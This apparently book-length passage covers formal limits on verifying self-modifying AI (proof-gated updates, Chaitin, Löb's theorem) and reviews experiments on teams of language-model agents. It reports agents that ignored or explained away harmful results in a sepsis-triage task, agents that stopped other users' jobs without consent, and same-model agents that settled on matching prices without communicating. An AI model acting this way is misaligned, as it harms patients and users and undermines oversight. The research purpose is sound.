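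Each guarantee is easy to achieve alone, because a gate can be sound by rejecting every update or avoid missing improvements by accepting every update. A more useful compromise is to accept an update only with a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes such a design from 2003. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and its goal, which is a utility function. It searches for a proof that rewriting part of its code would be useful, and makes the change when it finds one. It can also rewrite the proof searcher this way.

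Schmidhuber argues that each rewrite is globally optimal because the machine must first prove that continuing to search for a better one isn't worthwhile. This optimality is relative to the axioms and to what the machine can prove. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that accepts only provable improvements misses infinitely many real ones. A program could list everything the gate will accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the true improvements. To show that an update is better, the gate may have to prove that the old program would never have succeeded, and some such facts have no proof.

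*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a different objection to agents that rely on proof. Their proofs about the environment depend on assumed probabilities, so the conclusions are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is again the problem of the wrong world model, which a complete proof system would not solve.

Scrivens's theorems about gates also concern a conflict between safety and progress, but that conflict comes from the statistical errors of classifiers rather than from undecidability.

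### Undecidable and merely expensive

Turing's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program that runs without new input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle, because a checker can run the program until one or the other happens. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so this exhaustive search could take far longer than the age of the universe.

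The same distinction applies to neural networks. Verifying a fixed ReLU network is NP-complete, so it can require a lot of computation, but an algorithm exists that always gives the right answer. Many practical limits on verification also come from the amount of computation required, so better algorithms or faster computers can reduce them.

A gate can also make its task finite by testing each proposal for a limited time. Moser and colleagues prove that if the number of proposals is also limited, testing them all will find an improvement if there is one. The update *q* no longer works, because running the whole gate inside itself would exceed the time limit. However, the gate can measure only what happens within that limit.

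A gate that approves updates when a measured score rises can let a planner's ability decline, even without an adversary. Suppose a planner can solve ten test tasks but exceeds the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0. An update makes it solve one task within the limit and fail another completely, while it still solves the other eight slowly. The measured score rises to 1, but the number of tasks it can solve falls to 9. After five such updates, the planner solves five tasks within the limit and fails the other five. The gate has correctly approved a rise in measured score from 0 to 5, but the planner can solve only half the tasks it could at the start. Occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

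### A limit based on complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) starts from a different measure. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. For most random strings of a million bits, no program much shorter than the string can print it.

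Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a sound formal theory can't prove K(*x*) > *n* for any particular string once *n* is large enough. Suppose a theory could do this for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could then search the theory's proofs for the first one showing that some string has complexity above a million, and print that string. If the search instructions take 10,000 bits and writing down the number one million takes about 20 more, then a program of about 10,020 bits prints a string that supposedly requires more than a million.

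Hasan lets *x* stand for a record of what an AI system received, what it did and what policy applied, and writes P(*x*) if the system complied. The theorem states that for large *n*, no sound theory can prove

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

Chaitin's argument applies directly, since a proof of this statement would include a proof that *x* is complex. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity. But this doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(*x*), not that *x* is complex.

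Suppose the policy requires every robot's log to end with an eight-bit code for "stop". One string in 256 complies, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and many of those strings are extremely complex. A checker can certify every one of them by reading the last eight bits. It can't prove that the log is complex, but the policy doesn't require that. Some policies, such as one requiring a program to run forever, do have compliant cases that can't be proved compliant. This happens because the policy is hard to check, and it can affect short records as well as long ones.

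Hasan recommends attaching a proof π to each record, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. The checker only has to decide whether π is valid, which is much easier than deciding whether a proof exists. If a safe action has no proof in the chosen theory, the system has to find another action. The theorem does not establish how often a system can find an action that is both useful and provably safe, which is the practical question.

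### Löb's theorem

A different limit applies when a system uses proofs to decide whether to trust another system's proofs. Let *T* now be a formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "φ has a proof in *T*". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that *T* can prove the natural-seeming principle □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", only for statements φ that *T* can already prove.

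The derivation uses three facts about *T*. If it proves a statement, it also proves that the statement has a proof. It can prove that □φ implies □□φ. And it can prove that proofs combine, so that if "φ implies ψ" and φ both have proofs, ψ has one too. Self-reference also supplies a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Now suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ:

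1. If ψ has a proof, then so does the equivalent statement □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ has a proof, then □ψ also has a proof.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of φ. So *T* proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption *T* proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so *T* has proved ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
6. From □ψ and step 4, *T* proves φ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence of Löb's theorem for self-modifying agents in 2013. Suppose a warehouse controller takes an action only after the theory *T* proves it safe. Before the controller could install a faster successor that uses the same rule and theory, *T* would have to prove the successor safe. The controller can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so *T* would need to prove, for every action, that if *T* proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T*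 would then prove *every* action safe, including driving into someone. If *T* proved the same principle for all statements, and not only those about safety, it would also prove "0 = 1".

The obstacle doesn't depend on the successor being more intelligent than the agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even confirm that its own present reasoning is sound. The obstacle doesn't prevent people outside the system from trusting *T* or proving it sound in a stronger theory.

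### Partial answers to the self-trust problem

One answer is for each system to approve only successors that use a weaker theory. A theory at level 10 can include the principle that everything provable at level 9 is true, level 9 the same principle about level 8, and so on. A system that starts at level 10 therefore runs out of levels after ten replacements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions in which the sequence of successors never ends and no agent falls below a set strength. Jilk objects that the proposed solutions always limit what the agent or its successors can do.

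*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) presents software for a more elaborate version in the theorem prover HOL4. Its example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. If every version keeps the same proof checker and replacement mechanism, engineers need to establish only once that the checker can be trusted. Updates that also change the replacement mechanism are harder to handle.

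For that case, they use assumptions about *strongly inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove they exist. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any versions it installs, behave safely for *t* updates. A new version has to come with a proof that, for every *t*, Safe(*t*, *v*) holds if there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. To rely on this proof, the old version has to assume one more cardinal than the new one, but it also has one more update ahead of it, so the differences cancel. Because *t* can be any number, the sequence of updates has no fixed end.

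This approach requires assuming that such nested cardinals exist for every *t*. That follows from the existence of a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists often assume but can't prove from the usual axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a real self-modifying system for future work.

A system can avoid the problem by requiring a weaker proof. The theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its whole proof checker, possibly with one that finds proofs faster, if they prove that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could already prove. They don't have to prove that the old checker was right.

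Another approach is to change the logic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency. Any such logic must give up at least one ingredient of the derivation above.

Trust can also be probabilistic. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems on that basis. The paper's first agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, where each plan covers every observation the agent might make. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself as long as results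 depend only on behaviour.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a realistic agent can't work out all its future decisions at once. Their second agent chooses one action at a time, which creates a coordination problem. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and may end up with $5. Such an agent would have reason to modify itself, so for the theorem Demski and colleagues have to assume that these situations don't arise. They call one version of this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with weaker ones.

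Even a satisfactory theorem of this kind would prove only that an agent would not choose to change its goal. An agent with a harmful goal would keep that goal too, so someone would still have to show that the original design was safe.

### Where the theorems apply

The table shows how undecidability and Löb's theorem affect each approach to safety. Hasan's theorem limits none of them, because none requires proving that a record is complex.

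| Approach | Undecidability | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a fixed network | no obstacle for ReLU networks, only high cost | doesn't arise |
| Re-checking every change | no checker can accept exactly the safe updates if an update may be any program | arises if the system must approve a new checker as strong as its own |
| Runtime guard | no obstacle if a fixed calculation can judge each action | arises only if the guard relies on proofs and must approve its own replacement |
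| Proof against a world model | an obstacle if the model includes arbitrary programs that run without limit | arises if the system designs successors that act on their own proofs |
| Statistical evidence | no obstacle to measuring failures in runs of limited length | doesn't arise |
| Norms and institutions | no obstacle to checking a finite set of rules, but no general test for whether agents will obey them | doesn't arise while the rules and the enforcer stay fixed |

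A guard for a language-model agent can run into undecidability when the agent proposes running a new program. The guard can easily check the recipient of a payment, but it can't determine in general what an arbitrary program will do. It could instead run the program in a closed environment, with no network connection or access to important files, and check each attempt to affect anything outside. For agents that build successors, Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor. The successors would then need the same kinds of input and output as the original, and Jilk is unsure whether a program could always determine that an agent had installed the governor correctly.

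## Whether groups of AI agents behave as social science predicts

No general test can establish whether agents will obey a set of rules, so anyone who relies on norms or institutions needs evidence about how agents behave in groups. Social science has many findings about groups of people, but they support a safety claim only if they also hold for AI agents. Researchers have recently looked for the bystander effect, one of the best known of these findings, in teams of language models.

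### The bystander experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) investigated why witnesses to an emergency often do nothing. Each student sat alone in a room and joined what they believed was a group discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker soon seemed to be having a severe seizure. The student couldn't find out how the other listeners were reacting.

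| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Sought help before the victim's voice cut off | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one bystander helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 s | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 s | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 s | 84% |

Darley and Latané attributed the falling percentages to diffusion of responsibility. A lone witness bears the whole duty to act and all the blame for not acting, while a witness in a group shares both and can assume that someone else is already helping. Students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so indifference doesn't explain their inaction. Those in the larger groups said that the other listeners had not affected their behaviour.

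The last column gives the chance that at least one bystander helps, using the experimenters' formula 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is one person's chance of helping and *n* is the number of bystanders. By the time the voice cut off, the victim's chances were about the same in all three cases, because the larger number of bystanders made up for the lower chance that each would act. The main effect of a larger group was to delay help. After 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone bystander and no chance of help from a group of five.

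Later research confirmed the effect on individuals but found that it depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined data from over 7,700 participants and found a moderate overall effect, which was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and the odds that somebody would help rose by about 10% with each additional bystander. Group membership also affects whether people help. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O’Mahony) describes an experiment in which Manchester United supporters were more likely to help an injured jogger who wore their team's shirt. FormIDEAble, the evacuation robot's software, relies on this kind of shared identity.

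Even among people, whether anyone helps depends on more than the size of the group. An engineer who wanted to use the bystander effect in a safety case would also have to know how dangerous the situation looks, whether the bystanders can see one another and what they have in common.

### Teams of coding agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. It tested five Anthropic models on tasks in which a safety goal conflicted with a business goal.

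In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 people, so a program that stayed within it could catch at most half of the cases.

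In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract many views while keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders couldn't message one another. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than a single agent.

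| Model | Sepsis: cases caught | Recommender: articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Its result on either task could not have been predicted from its capability or from its result on the other task.

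Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with harmless requests and some with requests such as evading sanctions. A language model graded the proposals for ethics. Teams running on Opus 4.1 clearly scored worse than a single agent, and teams running on Opus 4.7 did too in some conditions. The gaps were smaller for the other models.

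### Evidence for diffusion of responsibility

To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts of every run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. In the sepsis task, teams did all three less often than single agents. Coders who noticed harm sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else.

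Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. A statistical analysis found that the difference fell to 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the recommender task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

The experimenters assigned agents to teams at random, so being in a team caused the lower scores. They did not assign the three behaviours, so the 84% is weaker evidence about the cause. Something else, such as a poor division of the work, could have produced both less testing and worse programs.

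The comparison with bystanders is also loose. Darley and Latané's students had no assigned roles, whereas each coder had one part of the program to write. A coder who ignores a fault in another part may simply be following instructions, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge. Their software experiments compared one agent with a team of fixed size, so they don't show whether each agent does less as the group grows.

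### Which remedies worked

The researchers tried many changes to the teams. The table gives the improvement in safety score over an unmodified team, in percentage points, averaged across the models.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
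| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. In the sepsis task, groups with a safety lead did about as well as a single agent. Telling *every* coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not bring groups up to that level, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

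The specification seems to have worked differently, probably by making each coder more cautious. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Combining it with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy, although this only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the recommender task.

### A separate agent for each user

The coding teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that each served a different user but had to share something, and compared them with one coordinator that served all the users. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models when the separate agents could exchange messages.

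| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

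In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The computing budget provides a test of group size, which the coding teams did not. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents ever acted in teams of 4, but only 10% did in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6 per team. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason for these drops.

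This looks like the bystander effect, but the usual explanation fits poorly because an agent that never acted left its own user's jobs undone and had no reason to think another agent would do them. Paliskara and colleagues suggest instead that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. A leader told to rank the jobs by value outperformed the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 users, but not 16.

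Models also differed in how they treated one another. In the budget setting, agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. A theory based only on the group's size and incentives would not predict this difference.

### Failures without a clear human parallel

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of AI groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Human groups also fail in these ways, but some of the causes in AI groups are specific to software.

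In the meal and travel tasks, users' requests reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but were in its context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67%. The software delivered each message as a new turn in the conversation, so an agent partway through a series of actions could finish the order before the message appeared. People can overlook messages too, but usually not because a message has to wait until they stop acting.

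Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases to see what would fix them. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns, and putting one agent in charge of checkout raised this only to 47.4%. The rate was 73.1% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Naming a leader helped in cases where nobody set priorities, but did almost nothing when the problem was unread messages.

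In the clinic experiment, agents failed in a way that no theory of human receptionists would have predicted. The software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. When GPT-5.6-terra agents worked without a messaging channel, 75 calls to retired agents went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents could compound into harmful results for a group. One reason is that agents often share a model. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of the study, reports that agents built on the same model varied little and often made the same important decisions. They also caused congestion by competing in the same way, and settled on matching prices without communicating.

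When agents vary little, adding more of them does less to raise the chance that someone helps the victim in Darley and Latané's experiment. Five bystanders who each help with probability 31% give the victim an 84% chance of getting help only if they decide independently. If five copies of a model always decide alike, the chance is still 31%, and adding more copies doesn't raise it.

### Conventions among language models

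People in a group often settle on a shared convention, such as a name for something, without anyone imposing it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models do the same. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if they matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent was given only its own last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

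With each of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents agreed on one letter, in most cases within about 15 rounds. The mathematical theory of such games, which also describes experiments with people, predicted this pattern well.

The theory also predicts that every letter is equally likely to win, but some letters won much more often than others, even for models whose agents showed no preference in their first choice. The bias developed as the agents built up different histories. In a game with only the letters M and Q, an agent with one history chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Changing arbitrary labels should not change the result, so this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the models as stand-ins for people.

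Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival letter. In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Groups of language models had tipping points too, but the size of the minority needed depended on the letter and the model, so the 25% figure did not carry over.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models developed conventions. They showed the rules of the game to 14 language models and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the group would converge. The agents may therefore have been reproducing published research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that a rule in the simulation code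 made agreement almost automatic.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that training data can affect such experiments but maintain that groups of models can still organise themselves. The uneven success of the letters gives their view some support, since merely following the textbook would not explain why a model favours one letter after some histories. But this unevenness doesn't show that the convergence itself was spontaneous.

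For safety, the origin of the behaviour matters less than whether it persists in new situations. An agent that coordinates because it recognises a famous game may stop when the same problem arises in an unfamiliar form, such as two robots negotiating over a loading bay. Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students also behave more as theory predicts in such games. Knowledge of social science can change people's behaviour too, though a language model may have read most of the field's literature.

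### Whether theories of crime apply to machines

In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) leaves open whether machines will simply mimic people and whether theories of human crime can explain offences between AI agents. He distinguishes *deviant* behaviour, which departs from expected norms, from *unlawful* behaviour, which breaks a codified rule, and *criminal* behaviour, which violates criminal law. Two agents that distort prices without clearly breaking the law would be deviant. This distinction is useful for monitoring because deviant behaviour can reveal a weakness before a crime occurs.

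A social science theory would apply to AI agents only if they met the conditions it assumes in people. Deterrence theory, for example, assumes that people know about a fine, expect to pay it and mind paying. A language-model agent may have no information about the fine unless its prompt mentions it, and may lose any record of earlier fines when a new session begins.

Researchers could test the theory in the simulated market of two firms by varying the chance and size of a fine while keeping the expected fine constant. A 50% chance of an $800 fine and a 20% chance of a $2,000 fine both cost $400 on average, more than the $356 that each firm gained by dividing the market. An agent that maximised its average profit would respond to both in the same way. If agents colluded more under one than the other, engineers would need a different model of deterrence, possibly a new one for each language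 model.

### Finding hazards, estimating rates and bounding the worst case

Social science has so far been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. The idea of diffusion of responsibility led Srinivasan and colleagues to check whether anyone tested the whole program, and it also suggested a remedy, naming a safety lead. Engineers can try such a remedy with little effort and measure whether it works, even if the idea behind it isn't true of machines in general.

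Estimating a rate requires much more, because a team's disadvantage on one task does not reliably predict its disadvantage on another. Small changes in instructions can also have large effects. In the clinic, new instructions about booking patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, and in POLIS merely publishing a limit changed what agents requested. A measured rate therefore applies to a particular model, team structure, task and set of instructions.

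None of these experiments can bound the worst case. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team about 30 times. Even if none of 30 runs failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence, and that limit would apply only to the conditions tested. A proof that relied on agents' social behaviour would need a limit that holds for every permitted condition, including groups that contain an agent trying to cause harm.

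### A test across retraining

This is harder for an adaptive system, because retraining may change the regularity. None of the experiments above retrained a model and repeated the measurement, but differences between successive Claude models give some idea of how much it can change. Between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the team's disadvantage rose from 36 to 59 points on the sepsis task and fell from 17 to 3 on the recommender.

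A convincing test would require predictions made in advance. Suppose engineers believe that diffusion of responsibility determines how often warehouse robots report a blocked fire exit. They could fit their model to the current robots in groups of 2, 4 and 8. Before the next update, they would publish a range for how often the retrained robots will report the exit in groups of 16. They would also predict which remedies will work, for example that making one robot responsible will increase reports but forcing every robot to read its messages will not. The situation should not resemble a published experiment, because the robots may reproduce results they learned in training.

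To add anything, the social model would also have to be more accurate than two simpler forecasts: that the new version will behave like the old one, and that a group will behave like a single robot tested alone.

The engineers would need 29 correct predictions in a row to be 95% confident that the predictions fail for at most one update in ten, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. This would take about a month with nightly updates, but more than seven years if a company replaced its language model every three months. The engineers would have to start counting again after a change in the training method.
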